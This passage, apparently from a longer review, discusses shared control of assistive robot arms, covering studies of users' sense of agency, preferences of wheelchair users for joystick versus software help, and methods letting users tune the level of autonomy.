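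The angle between the user's command and the robot's motion is also a poor detector of wrong goals. If the user wants the bottle 30° to the right but the software steers towards the cup at 45°, the angle is only about 13°, even at α = 0.89. If another user does want the cup but pushes straight ahead, the angle at α = 0.5 is 22.5°, which is larger even though the robot has the right goal.

### Who has the control that the user gives up

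In Collier and colleagues' experiment, any control the user lost went to the software. Yang and colleagues asked 21 survey respondents about robots that other people might also control. They included a robot operated by a remote professional because companies were promising in 2025 to put such robots in homes within a year.

Their statistical model predicts the sense of agency, on a scale from 1 to 5, from whether the robot acts autonomously (A = 1 if so) and whether a third party programs or operates it (T = 1 if so):

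agency = 3.365 − 0.865·A − 1.996·T + 0.980·A·T

The fully autonomous robot counts as having third-party involvement because its manufacturer programs it.

| Robot | Calculation | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled by its user | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| Programmed by its user | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |
| Operated by a professional | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |

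Making the robot autonomous lowers the score by 0.865 points if no third party is involved. When one is involved, the last term in the formula adds 0.980 points, which more than offsets the drop. Respondents who had already handed control to a third party didn't seem to care whether that person used a program or a joystick.

Some of this may be an artefact of the scale. Without the last term, the fully autonomous robot would score 0.5, below the scale's minimum of 1. Two robots scored so close to the minimum that the survey could have missed a real difference between them.

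The robot programmed by its user preserved much of the user's sense of agency relative to the other robots, because the user had decided in advance what it should do. Its score of 2.5 was nevertheless below the midpoint of the scale. Respondents wrote that they could teach it, test it and correct it. One preferred it for playing board games with an ill mother, because it "learns from me directly" and would represent its owner better.

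Respondents who said they trusted third parties gave ratings 1.25 points higher, which raises the professional's robot to about 2.6, level with the one its user programmed. Others worried about strangers seeing their post or their address.

How much control people wanted also depended on what could go wrong. For watering plants and fetching the mail, the two autonomous robots were the most popular. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, respondents overwhelmingly ranked the robot they would control themselves first and the fully autonomous one last. A single level of autonomy would therefore not suit every chore.

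### Choosing dinner by brain signal

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of robot autonomy in an interface meant for people who can't use a joystick. The 30 participants, however, were healthy adults. They worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, where each controlled a mobile robot and had ten minutes to get a particular meal and drink to the table. An eye tracker followed their gaze, scalp electrodes picked up imagined movements to the left or right, and clenching the jaw cancelled a choice.

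In assisted teleoperation, participants drove the robot by looking at direction zones on the screen, chose objects by looking at them, and chose actions by imagining movements. In shared control, they only had to look at a destination, and the robot drove itself there. In full automation, they chose a food and a drink by imagining movements, and the robot did the rest.

| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared control | Full automation |
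|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average completion time | 482 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 249 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Participants generally preferred full automation, which also had the lowest workload. The level of autonomy only slightly affected their sense of agency. It significantly affected scores on the questionnaire's positive half, about feeling in control (p = 0.046), but not on the negative half, about feeling helpless. No two levels differed significantly. The difference closest to significance was between shared control and full automation, with shared control scoring higher (p = 0.065).

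Even if that difference is real, autonomy may not be the cause. Shared control used gaze to choose the object, but full automation used imagined movement alone. The program that decoded imagined movements was right 59% of the time in offline tests, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. No pair ran out of time under full automation, so all five failures involved the wrong food or drink. People who get the wrong item have good reason to feel less in control, whatever the robot's level of autonomy.

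Full automation also limited users to a short menu. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) describes an experiment in which people had a stronger sense of agency when they had more options to choose from.

Participants gave the most commands under assisted teleoperation, yet their sense of agency wasn't significantly higher than under full automation. Giving commands doesn't make people feel in control if the robot fails to deliver the meal.

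### Help at the right moment

The loss of agency may also depend on when help arrives. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, studied a type of artificial hand that the wearer closes by moving the opposite shoulder to pull a cable. Twenty people without limb differences wore the shoulder harness and controlled a gripper on a screen. When the object in the gripper started to slip, they had to squeeze to stop it. Software also closed the gripper after a delay of 0 to 600 milliseconds, and participants felt its action through the cable.

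Participants' own median reaction time was 380 milliseconds. Among the conditions with assistance, their average sense of agency was highest when help came after 400 or 500 milliseconds, about when they reacted themselves. They described this help as "natural" and "synchronous", although most could tell it was there.

Delaying the assistance reduced the loss of the sense of agency but did not eliminate it, as every assisted condition scored below the unassisted one. Later assistance was also less effective. Immediate assistance shortened the object's fall by 25 centimetres on average, compared with 2.5 centimetres for assistance after half a second. Some of the assistance that felt most like the user's own action came when the user no longer needed it.

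It isn't obvious how to apply this to an arm that takes several seconds to reach a cup. Collier and colleagues' arm moved only while the user pushed the joystick, yet the sense of agency still fell. Matching the start of the user's movement may not be enough if the arm then goes somewhere else.

### When automation increases the sense of agency

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) found that automation can make people feel more in control. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. The software removed a fixed percentage of the distance between the cursor and the centre, so 33% automation corresponds to α = 0.33.

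In two experiments with 30 people each, participants felt more in control at 33% automation than with none. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings didn't differ significantly from those with no automation. They felt less in control only at 95% and 100%. Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small contribution from the user may be enough to maintain the sense of agency.

In a 2015 experiment by Wen and colleagues, 17 people used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In half the trials, when the dot was already heading roughly the right way, the computer ignored commands that would have turned it away from the square. Participants didn't know about this assistance, and it raised their sense of agency. In 2017, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura extended the experiment and found that assistance could raise the sense of agency even when people knew about it, as Ueda and colleagues report.

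People felt more in control when the assistance ignored their commands, but only if the dot responded slowly. When the delay was 400 or 700 milliseconds, they made many mistakes, and the assistance improved both their times and their ratings of control. It changed neither at 100 milliseconds, when people managed well on their own.

This may explain the conflict with Collier and colleagues' results. Their task required movement in three directions, and the joystick had three axes, so nobody had to switch modes. Participants could already make the arm do roughly what they wanted without help, so the software could add little except a straighter path. Someone who needs four modes to pick up a cup has much less control to lose, so moderate help might raise their sense of agency, as it did for people steering the slow dot. These experiments did not test this prediction, and Collier and colleagues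 caution that their findings may not apply to disabled users.

The user's sense of control also depends on the kind of help. In the cursor task, the user and the software always had the same visible target, so the software mostly finished movements that the user had begun. But a robot arm can reach a cup by many routes, and the software may choose a different one from the user. The 2019 review by Wen and colleagues describes a remotely operated construction machine. Its operators felt almost as much in control as under manual control when the software blended an ideal path with their own, but their sense of agency fell sharply when it steered them towards the goal.

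### Feeling in control without having control

A drop in the user's sense of agency does not necessarily mean that the robot is misaligned. In Collier and colleagues' experiment, people felt less in control even though the robot always had the right goal. That loss counts as misalignment only for users who value steering the robot themselves.

Misalignment can also go unnoticed. In some of Ueda and colleagues' conditions, the software increased the user's tracking error. When it increased the error by 66%, people felt less in control. When it increased the error by 33%, the drop in felt control wasn't statistically significant, but people rated their performance as worse, so they seem to have blamed themselves for some of the error the software added.

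A system can even preserve users' sense of control after removing all their actual control. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked 24 people to press a key to brake a moving circle so that it stopped in a square. They told participants that in some trials the circle would stop by itself, whatever they did. It did so in 86% of all trials. Participants rated how much they had stopped the circle themselves, from 0 to 10.

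The average rating was 6.8 when the key worked and still 5.8 when it did nothing. It rose to 6.1 if the circle flashed as users pressed the useless key. A flash at a random moment lowered the rating, so the well-timed flash raised it by seeming to respond to the user. In a repeat with 24 new people, the flash raised the average from 5.1 to 5.5.

The flash made only a small difference. The 5.8 is more worrying, because people felt that much control even without it. An earlier paper, *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2020), suggests why. A visible goal and a gradual stop both make people feel more in control of an automatic system, and a robot arm approaching a cup normally has both.

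A user who may have to stop a robot arm needs to stay alert, and a sense of control may help. Wen and colleagues argue that people who feel in control watch a machine more closely. Drivers using cruise control, for example, take longer to brake in an emergency. But Nakashima and Kumada warn that an illusion of control could make people careless, and that designers could use it to deceive them. A company that judged its robot by users' ratings of how much control they feel could raise those ratings by adding a light that flashes whenever the joystick moves, even though the light gives users no more control.

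The illusion of control depends on the machine's goal matching the user's. Everyone in the braking experiment was trying to stop the circle in the square, which was roughly where the software was going to stop it anyway. Anyone who had tried to stop it halfway across the screen would have discovered that the key did nothing. With a robot arm, a questionnaire after a successful grasp can't reveal whether the user could have made the arm do something else. A better test is to ask the user to change cups halfway through the reach and see whether the arm follows.

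## How much autonomy do people with motor impairments want?

Most participants in the studies described so far had no motor impairment. People with motor impairments may weigh control against effort differently, but only a handful of studies have included them. In those studies, autonomy reliably reduced effort and often saved time. But in the two studies where participants tried both a joystick and software help and then chose between them, 12 of 22 people chose the joystick.

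### Less effort, but no more satisfaction

In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues worked with ten people who had injured their spinal cords at the neck, on average 17 years earlier. Most could not grasp any of the six test objects, which included a juice bottle and a remote control. Once a week for three weeks, the participants spent an hour or two using a robot arm to fetch these objects from a shelf at counter height and another near the floor.

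The researchers split the participants at random into two groups. The manual group moved and turned the gripper with on-screen buttons. The autonomous group clicked on an object in the video from the gripper's camera, and the arm moved to it and grasped it. Nearly everyone clicked with a trackball and a switch, and one person used speech.

In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), the group that controlled a robot arm manually improved a great deal with practice. By the end, the manual and autonomous groups took about as long per task, though the autonomous group needed significantly less effort. Participants then rated how the arm affected their competence, adaptability and self-esteem on a scale from −3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the autonomous group 2.00.

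This result is too weak to show that users prefer manual control, though people often cite it as evidence that they do. Kim and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. If the groups were equal in size, the difference of 0.19 is only about 0.6 of its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The autonomous group also scored higher on self-esteem, 1.90 against 1.70. Each participant used only one of the two modes, so none could compare them. It is safer to conclude that saving people effort did not make them noticeably more satisfied.

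The pattern within each group is more informative. In the autonomous group, people who clicked more were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.9). In the manual group the correlation was only −0.3, so people seem to have forgiven their own inefficiency more readily than the robot's. The trend lines show about equal satisfaction in the two groups near the autonomous system's best performance. Each group had only about five people, though, so one unusual participant could change these correlations a lot. In *Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients*, a set of slides on the same experiment, Kim concludes that the autonomous interface was not as fast and convenient as its users expected.

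The feeding study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied autonomy in smaller steps. Its ten participants all had mobility impairments, and most had quadriplegia. In the "low autonomy" mode, they made three choices for each bite, covering pickup, timing and delivery. In other trials the robot made one of these choices for them, sometimes making a deliberate mistake and correcting it on the next try.

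Ratings did not differ significantly between the levels of autonomy. Participants agreed that low autonomy took more effort than the fully autonomous feeding they had tried earlier, but letting the robot make one of the three choices didn't help, probably because it still stopped twice per bite to ask a question. Eight other people with impairments watched videos of the trials, and their ratings did not differ significantly either.

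### The joystick against the touchscreen

The best evidence on joysticks comes from two studies of the popcorn-making arm that takes over when its user touches a circle on a screen, since the feeding trials didn't involve a joystick. In the 2024 study, Styler and colleagues recruited ten power wheelchair users at the National Veterans Wheelchair Games. Five had spinal cord injuries, three had had strokes and two had multiple sclerosis. Each participant made popcorn once with the software's help and once with the joystick alone.

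The software cut the average time from 940 seconds to 328 and the number of mode switches from 165 to 17. It also significantly reduced mental demand, although participants rated the two methods about equally usable. Using the joystick, 30% of participants placed the lid on the jug at the first attempt, compared with 90% using the software.

Participants then made popcorn a third time with help on request. A researcher stood in for the software and took over the arm whenever a participant asked. Seven people asked for help, either with a single movement such as "up" or with a whole step such as getting the lid and putting it on the jug. Afterwards, seven participants said they liked the joystick best of the three methods, and three chose help on request. Nobody chose the touchscreen method, which was the fastest of those the researchers timed.

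They said that the joystick gave them independence and a sense of accomplishment. One explained that the hand doing the work wasn't theirs, but "my hand is on the joystick". Others wanted to learn how the arm worked by driving it. The researchers' script described the software as taking over, which may have discouraged some people from asking for help. One participant, told that they could say "robot takeover", replied, "I'm not a coward."

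These ten people were not typical of those who buy robot arms. The Games attract competitive, outgoing people, and eight of the ten could already drink from a cup unaided, so for them using the robot was a new skill to master rather than the only way to get a drink. The ten had a median score of 83 out of 128 on a questionnaire about arm and hand function, compared with 5 among current owners of such arms.

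In the follow-up, *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a more varied group of twelve people aged 20 to 77, with conditions including muscular dystrophy, cerebral palsy and spinal cord injury. Three had severe difficulty with self-care, and two had none. All were new to robot arms and did two kitchen tasks, getting a drink (six steps) and making microwave popcorn (ten steps). In the shared-control mode, the user drove the arm close to an object and the software handled most of the fine control.

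| Task and method | Total of average step times | Median workload (0 to 100) | Median usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink, joystick | 596 s | 40.4 | 67.5 |
| Drink, shared control | 340 s | 22.5 | 72.5 |
| Popcorn, joystick | 1,130 s | 50.4 | 65 |
| Popcorn, shared control | 722 s | 24.6 | 72.5 |

The times include failed attempts, which the researchers stopped after five minutes per step. The difference in workload was significant, but the difference in usability was not. Six participants preferred shared control, five preferred the joystick, and one liked both.

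In both studies, everyone used the software first and the joystick second. Practice should therefore have improved their performance with the joystick, which makes the software's advantage in speed more convincing. But this order also makes their preferences harder to interpret, because participants gave their opinions soon after succeeding with the joystick at a task they had already watched the software do.

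### Where the joystick keeps up

The 2025 totals hide large differences between steps, as these six show.

| Step | Joystick: time (success rate) | Shared control: time (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet | 195 s (39%) | 16 s (100%) |
| Pour the kernels | 170 s (78%) | 30 s (100%) |
| Place the lid on the jug | 180 s (57%) | 119 s (67%) |
| Bring the cup to the mouth and drink | 76 s (96%) | 75 s (91%) |
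| Fill the cup with water | 65 s (100%) | 88 s (96%) |
| Open the microwave | 119 s (100%) | 133 s (83%) |

The software had a big advantage in opening a cabinet door and in pouring. The door swings in an arc, so the robot's hand has to slide and turn together, but the joystick puts those movements in different modes. Several participants tried to open the door by sliding alone, and it bounced back. Pouring also requires sliding and turning, and from a wheelchair it was hard to see whether the cup was over the jug.

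Opening the microwave takes one push on a button, but the software first had to line the arm up with a printed tag, which took time and sometimes failed. Bright sunlight washed out the tag in one trial, and impatient users interrupted the alignment in two others. When filling the cup and drinking, users did much of the work themselves in either mode, so the software had less to speed up.

A study in a user's own home found a similar division. For *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) built fabric sleeves that detect the faint muscle signals that remain when a paralysed person tries to move their wrists. Two people with quadriplegia provided signals for testing the sleeves, but only one used them to control a robot. He was 39, had complete quadriplegia, and had never used a robot at home. Over twelve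 days, he used attempted wrist movements to control a wheeled robot fitted with an arm.

The first five days were spent adjusting the system. In the following week he did eight tasks, including drinking from a cup, wiping his face and photographing his aquarium. Each task took two to thirteen minutes. He rated the system's usability above the usual average of 68 every day but one.

For the first part of that week he steered without help, apart from software that slowed the robot near obstacles. Later he had two forms of assistance, one that lined the robot up with an object he named and one that guided it between rooms while he kept signalling it to go forward. Fetching an energy drink from the kitchen took 738 seconds in one unassisted trial and averaged 517 seconds in two assisted ones.

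He was sometimes as fast without help when objects were close by, because he could see them directly and through the robot's cameras. In one trial the software mistook a two-coloured cup for its lid, and the task took 75 seconds longer than it had without help. He learned to avoid such errors by saying "cup with lid" instead of "cup".

Drinking from the cup was the only task he repeated every day. His time fell by about 33 seconds a day through practice alone and by about 55 seconds a day with the alignment software, which also made his times more consistent from trial to trial. By the last day, he was faster with assistance than without it and rated it more usable, with a similar workload. Because these results come from one man over a few days, they can show that such a system works in a real home, but not how much another user should expect to gain.

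### What makes people want more help

Fatigue is the reason participants gave most readily for wanting more assistance. One person in the 2024 study asked for help near the end because they were tired, and another was too exhausted to finish the joystick trial. Even people who preferred the joystick said they would use the software on days when they felt ill. The 2025 study began with a single six-hour session, but it tired the first five participants so much that the researchers redesigned it and discarded those participants' data. The amount of assistance a person wants may therefore change over the course of a day.

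Risk can make people want more robot autonomy or less. In the survey of imagined household robots by Yang and colleagues, people wanted more personal control over dangerous chores, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies. In the 2024 study, one wheelchair user wanted the robot to handle hot drinks more automatically, and another asked for help to avoid spilling kernels. The risks differ because users have the judgement to choose a safe snack but may not have the steady hand needed to carry hot tea.

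Neither kind of control makes a robot suitable for every task. One man in the 2025 study said bowel care was the hardest task to find a caregiver for, and that he would try a machine that could help. But he has no feeling in that part of his body and would be scared to use a gripper.

Participants in the feeding study said they would accept a robot that failed to pick up food about 30% of the time, or made errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. This tolerance is surprisingly high, perhaps because the robot in the study always recovered on its second try. One participant thought autonomy was better for most things but wanted the robot to ask what to do after a failure.

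People may also lose patience with a robot that is merely slow. In *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics*, Karim, Nanavati and colleagues (2023) showed a man with quadriplegia simulated videos of a feeding robot looking for his plate when he wasn't sitting square to the table. His favourite method was to steer the arm roughly into place and let it do the rest, and he said he would use this method "99% of the time". But if the robot needed more than 30 seconds to take over, he would rather find the plate himself.

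What people want also depends on whether they have company. Participants in the feeding study preferred voice commands when they ate alone, but rated a tablet or switch higher when they ate with a caregiver, since talking to the robot could interrupt the conversation. They also tended to feel safer with a slower robot when they were talking, although the difference wasn't significant. A participant in the 2025 study could imagine using the software to get a guest a drink, once driving the arm was no longer a novelty.

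The alternative to autonomy is sometimes a caregiver's help rather than a joystick. Nine of the twelve people in the 2025 study said they would try a task with the arm before asking a caregiver, especially when they were alone. One would still ask a caregiver who was in the room, because that was quicker.

People get faster with the joystick as they practice, as the manual group did in Kim and colleagues' study, so the software helps them less. Practice may also make steering dull. None of these studies lasted long enough to show which effect is stronger.

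There is only weak evidence that people with more severe impairments want more autonomy. In the feeding study, the six people with the most limited movement gave significantly higher ratings on questions about control and effort than the other four. But they did so at every level of autonomy, so they may just have liked the robot more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with more movement expected more of the robot. One of the veterans in the 2024 study thought that a friend with a higher-level injury might benefit more from autonomous control. This is plausible, but the study had too few such people to check.

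### Ten people at a time

Small studies are normal in this field. Of the 195 papers on shared control that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually means the researchers demonstrated the system themselves or ran no user study. Among studies with more than two participants, the median was ten. Assistive robots account for 49 of the papers, and the rest cover surgery, drones and other uses, so these figures don't show how many disabled people took part.

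A study with more participants may still include few intended users. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people adjusted the arbitration for themselves, but only four had spinal cord injuries.

With only ten participants, a preference has to be overwhelming before we can generalize much from it. Seven out of ten chose the joystick in 2024. Even if they had been a random sample of wheelchair users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. For the five out of twelve in 2025, the range is 15% to 72%. The apparent shift towards shared control could easily be chance, so it is no evidence that the software had improved enough to change people's minds.

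The participants also had little time with the robots. Those in the three-week study had at most six hours, and the 2024 sessions lasted no more than two, including training and the interview. Owners get months of practice and repeat everyday tasks such as making breakfast. In both popcorn studies, the arm was clamped to a table, where it sometimes blocked the view. An owner would have it at the side of the wheelchair and could turn the chair to see better.

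### A taste for control, or bad software?

People who choose a slower and more tiring method seem to want something the software leaves out. If they value steering, software that minimises only time and effort is misaligned with them, as in the earlier example of the user who would wait an extra minute for the chance to steer. Alternatively, they may want exactly what the software is designed to do, but reject it because it works badly. In that case the problem is incompetence, and better software would solve it.

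Some of the evidence fits the rival explanation well. In Kim and colleagues' study, the autonomous group was as satisfied as the manual group when the system worked at its best, but its satisfaction fell steeply when the system needed more clicks. In the 2025 study, some people preferred the joystick because the software sometimes couldn't find a path or failed to finish a step.

Unreliability can't explain the 2024 result, though. The software completed the first four steps at the first attempt for all ten participants, and it did better than they did on the other two. It was also almost three times as fast. Yet nobody chose it as their favourite method, and the reasons they gave were about independence, accomplishment and learning, so at least some of them valued controlling the arm for its own sake.

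By preferring the joystick, the participants accepted about ten extra minutes for a batch of popcorn. That delay matters little at a sporting event, where making popcorn is a challenge and a researcher is watching, but it matters much more to someone who is hungry and faces it at every meal. The preference is probably real, but these studies can't show how strong it would be in daily life.

All ten participants in the 2024 study were positive about the arm moving by itself, and many wanted this as a backup, so preferring to steer doesn't mean opposing autonomy. Outside an experiment, if the software acts only when the user touches a circle, someone who would rather steer can leave the circle alone and lose nothing. Misalignment arises when the software takes over without being asked, or when a manufacturer decides that the joystick is no longer necessary.

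Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same people versions of the software that fail at different rates and letting them choose between the software and the joystick for each task over several weeks. If unreliability is the whole problem, people should stop using the joystick once the software stops failing. Any joystick use that remained after the novelty wore off would show how much they value steering.

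## How can users set the level of autonomy themselves?

Users could set the level of autonomy themselves. Someone who prefers the joystick on most days but wants help when tired could change the setting, so the robot wouldn't need to predict which they want. The user tries a setting, sees how the arm behaves, and adjusts the help until it suits them. Nobody has to write down the user's utility function. This approach suits users who value steering, since they can turn the help down, as well as users whose wishes change, since they can adjust it again.

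### Asking for more or less help

In a study by Gopinath and colleagues, 17 participants adjusted a robot arm's autonomy by giving spoken instructions. A conventional controller minimises a quantity that an engineer has defined, such as time plus energy. The researchers left this quantity undefined because it would have to account for comfort, independence and satisfaction, and they let users minimise it themselves through their adjustments.

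The arbitration weight α depended on the software's confidence c, which rose when the user's and the software's commands agreed and when the hand was near the target. Three numbers determined how c became α:

α = 0 when c is below θ₁

α = θ₃·(c − θ₁)/(θ₂ − θ₁) when c is between θ₁ and θ₂

α = θ₃ when c is above θ₂

Help starts at a confidence of θ₁ and reaches its maximum, θ₃, at a confidence of θ₂. Participants asked for "more", "less", "little more" or "little less" help, and an operator changed these numbers by 0.1 for a full request or 0.05 for a "little" one. If a request reversed the one before it, the step was halved to keep the setting from swinging back and forth.

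Suppose θ₁ = 0.3, θ₂ = 0.7 and θ₃ = 0.6. At a confidence of 0.5, α is 0.30. After the user says "more", the values become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and α rises to 0.53. If the user then says "less", they become 0.15, 0.65 and 0.65, and α falls to 0.46. In the published scheme, "less" also lowers θ₁, so help becomes weaker but starts sooner, which is the wrong change for a user who complains that the robot interferes too early.

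Four of the participants had spinal cord injuries at the neck, and 13 had no injury. They used a joystick to move the robot's hand into position to grasp a mug or a box, and to move a spoon to one of two bowls. Before tuning, they tried the joystick alone and three preset levels of help. Tuning took ten minutes on average and never more than 15.

Gopinath and colleagues concluded that people don't tune only for performance. Each person tuned the arm's level of help once per task, for a total of 34 rounds. In seven rounds, the chosen setting was slower than maximum help by at least one standard error, and in 14 it needed more mode switches. The participants had already tried maximum help and could have chosen it. But each average came from only three trials. If the two settings had been equally fast, chance alone would have made the chosen setting appear that much slower in roughly five to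 eight rounds.

The second task provides better evidence. Participants started with the setting they had chosen for the first task and could adjust it further. Those without injuries, who needed the help least, reduced it (p = 0.006) and performed worse, giving up performance for control. Those with spinal cord injuries increased the help (p = 0.020) and got faster, with fewer mode switches. Only four participants had injuries, too few to show that other users with such injuries would choose the same way.

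The tuned settings also narrowed the difference in speed between the two groups enough that it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.096, against 0.027 at maximum help). Gopinath and colleagues call this statistical equivalence, but a comparison involving four people can easily miss a real difference. Some of the narrowing may also have come from uninjured participants slowing themselves down.

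### Adjusting the help during a task

These participants could change the settings only between attempts, and only through an operator. *An Approach for Online User Customization of Shared Autonomy* (Jain and Argall, 2016) proposes a control that users can operate while the arm is moving. Jain and Argall consulted an occupational therapist and a user with quadriplegia, and built four prototypes. The knob requires some use of the thumb and fingers. The slider needs only a sideways hand movement, and the two button versions need only a light press.

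Each device produces a number between 0 and 1, which could set any of three things.

| What the number sets | Effect of turning it up | If the software is unsure of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed for maximum help | The robot takes over more gradually | It helps less |
| Maximum α | The robot can take a larger share | It helps less |
| α itself | The robot takes a larger share at once | It helps just as much |

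Turning the control up gives the user less help with the first option but more with the other two, so a designer would probably want to reverse the first control.

Setting α directly leaves the user to judge when help is appropriate. This is an advantage if the user understands the situation better than the software does, but the software pulls just as hard when its prediction of the user's goal is very uncertain. Setting a maximum for α offers more protection. At 0.5, pushing straight against the software only stops the robot's hand, so a user who sets the maximum below 0.5 can always back away from the wrong cup, however high the software's confidence.

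Jain and Argall planned to compare the options with people who have motor impairments, but the paper reports no results. The closest test is the dial study by Collier and colleagues, in which participants seldom adjusted α during a movement. Jain's later work, *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (2019), took a more automatic approach, using an optimisation procedure to fit the model of human intent to each user.

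### A separate weight for each direction

A single α applies to every degree of freedom. If the user is content to let the software bring the hand to the right height but wants to choose how the wrist turns, no value of α suits both. The problem is worst near the target, where many systems raise α towards 1. By then the hand is nearly in the right place, but the user may not have started turning the wrist.

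Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, give each direction i its own weight α_i. For movement in a straight line, they first compute how much help would be due at a given distance from the goal:

P_i = 1 − erf(distance left in direction i / distance at the start)

Here erf is a standard curve that rises from 0 towards 1, so P_i grows as the goal gets closer. A different curve handles rotation. In their system the operator moves a hand in front of a camera and the robot's hand follows, so the two can be at different distances from the goal. The software computes P_i for each and chooses a weight between them:

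α_i = P_i(user) + B_i·[P_i(robot) − P_i(user)]

B_i is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how willing the user is to accept help in that direction. The software calculates it from the user's current and previous movements, progress so far, and earlier attempts, using a psychological model of how people change pace as they approach a goal. B_i is highest when the user's expected change of speed is slightly below the robot's. It falls to zero when the user shows no sign of changing speed in that direction, or is going much faster than the robot.

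For example, if the robot's hand has half its vertical distance left, P is 0.48. If the user's hand has 80% left, P is 0.26. An unwilling user gets a vertical α of 0.26 and a fully willing one gets 0.48. The weights for the other directions may be quite different.

Ten volunteers with an average age of about 25 used this system and a single-weight one to move kitchen utensils from a holder to a bin. The researchers made the task harder by adding a delay and errors in the robot's target positions. Separate weights cut the time for three attempts from 223 seconds to 152 (p = 0.014). The success rate was 45% with separate weights and 33% with a single weight, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.092). With separate weights, the robot moved in broadly the direction the user commanded 98% of the time, up from 90%. This is weak evidence of better assistance, since a robot that gave no help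 would score 100%.

The method may suit joystick users less well. Someone moving a hand in front of a camera can slide and turn it at the same time, so a still wrist suggests they don't want to turn it. A joystick user in a mode that only slides the robot's hand can't turn its wrist even if they want to. Software that mistook this for unwillingness would withhold help where mode switching makes it most valuable. Bowman and Zhang acknowledge that conventional arbitration may be better for interfaces with few degrees of freedom.

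Another way to divide control of the arm is to fix in advance which joints the software may move and let the user decide when it moves them. *Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving* (Padmanabha, Majidi and Erickson, 2025) describes one such system, called Driver Assistance. The user steers a mobile robot with head movements, names an object, and switches on software that lines the gripper up with it. Henry Evans, a non-speaking man with quadriplegia, tested it at home during a seven-day study. It cut the time he needed to fetch a can of drink by 70% and lowered his ratings of mental demand and effort by four points on a seven-point scale. These large effects come from only one, very experienced participant.

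### Letting corrections through

Some systems filter the user's commands instead of blending them. A common filter passes a command if it points in roughly the same direction as the software's plan and blocks it otherwise. This causes problems when the plan is slightly wrong. If the gripper has missed the cup and the user tries to back out and try again, the filter blocks the correction because the software still plans to move forward.

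Bowman, in *Advanced Shared Autonomy from Controlled Environments to the Real-World for Object Telemanipulation*, proposes a filter that considers whether the disagreement is growing or shrinking. It borrows a formula from the physics of collisions and applies it to each direction separately:

e = (user's command now − software's command now) / (software's previous command − user's previous command)

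If e is between −1 and 1, the gap between the two commands has shrunk, and the filter passes the user's command unchanged. Suppose the software plans to move forward at 4 centimetres per second at both steps. The user backs out at 2 centimetres per second and then at 1. The gap shrinks from 6 to 5, so e is −0.83 and the hand backs away, whereas the common filter would have stopped the hand.

If the user's backward command instead jumps from 2 to 4, the gap grows to 8 and e is −1.33. The filter selects the slowest speed that is no further from the user's current command than the arm's actual speed was from the command one step earlier. If the hand had been still, that earlier difference was 2 centimetres per second, so the hand would now back away at 2 centimetres per second, half as fast as the user asked. The user can still retreat, but a sudden lurch is less likely to knock the cup over.

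Ten volunteers, again moving utensils to a bin, succeeded in 64% of attempts with this filter and 39% with the common one (p < 0.001). Successful attempts took an average of 39 seconds instead of 56. Bowman also reports that the filter accepted 97% of commands, compared with 68% for the common one, but this counts as accepted any command that moved the robot in broadly the right direction, even if the filter had slowed it.

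Bowman lists sensitivity to noisy input as a limitation and warns that small movements in a hand the user is trying to hold still could make the robot vibrate. A tremor would be worse, because each jerk that takes the hand further from the software's plan looks like an overreaction. The volunteers, whose average age was 24, controlled the robot with hand movements.

### Changing what the robot does

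All these methods adjust how much the software contributes. Users may also want to change what it contributes, and end-user programming lets them specify the robot's behaviour themselves. In *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how people do this on the spot rather than in advance. An older kind of customisation applies to the controls. Dragan, in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, describes letting users change how their movements map to the robot's.

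Hundreds of people in the United States use Obi, a commercial feeding robot with a spoon and four bowls, which follows fixed paths to a preset place near the user's mouth. *VoicePilot* (2024) describes a speech interface for a research version of Obi. The interface uses a large language model, so users can explain how they want to be fed much as they would to a caregiver. In *Towards an LLM-Based Speech Interface for Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Yuan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2024) tried such an interface with 11 older adults at an independent living facility. Each had a sheet of example commands, which is useful because users can't see what an open-ended interface can do.

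FEAST, a more recent feeding system, allows more lasting changes. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), users state preferences in speech or text, and a language model turns them into edits to the robot's behaviour tree, the branching plan that determines what it does in each situation. Users can also invent their own gestures for controlling the robot. An occupational therapist who had never used the system personalised it successfully.

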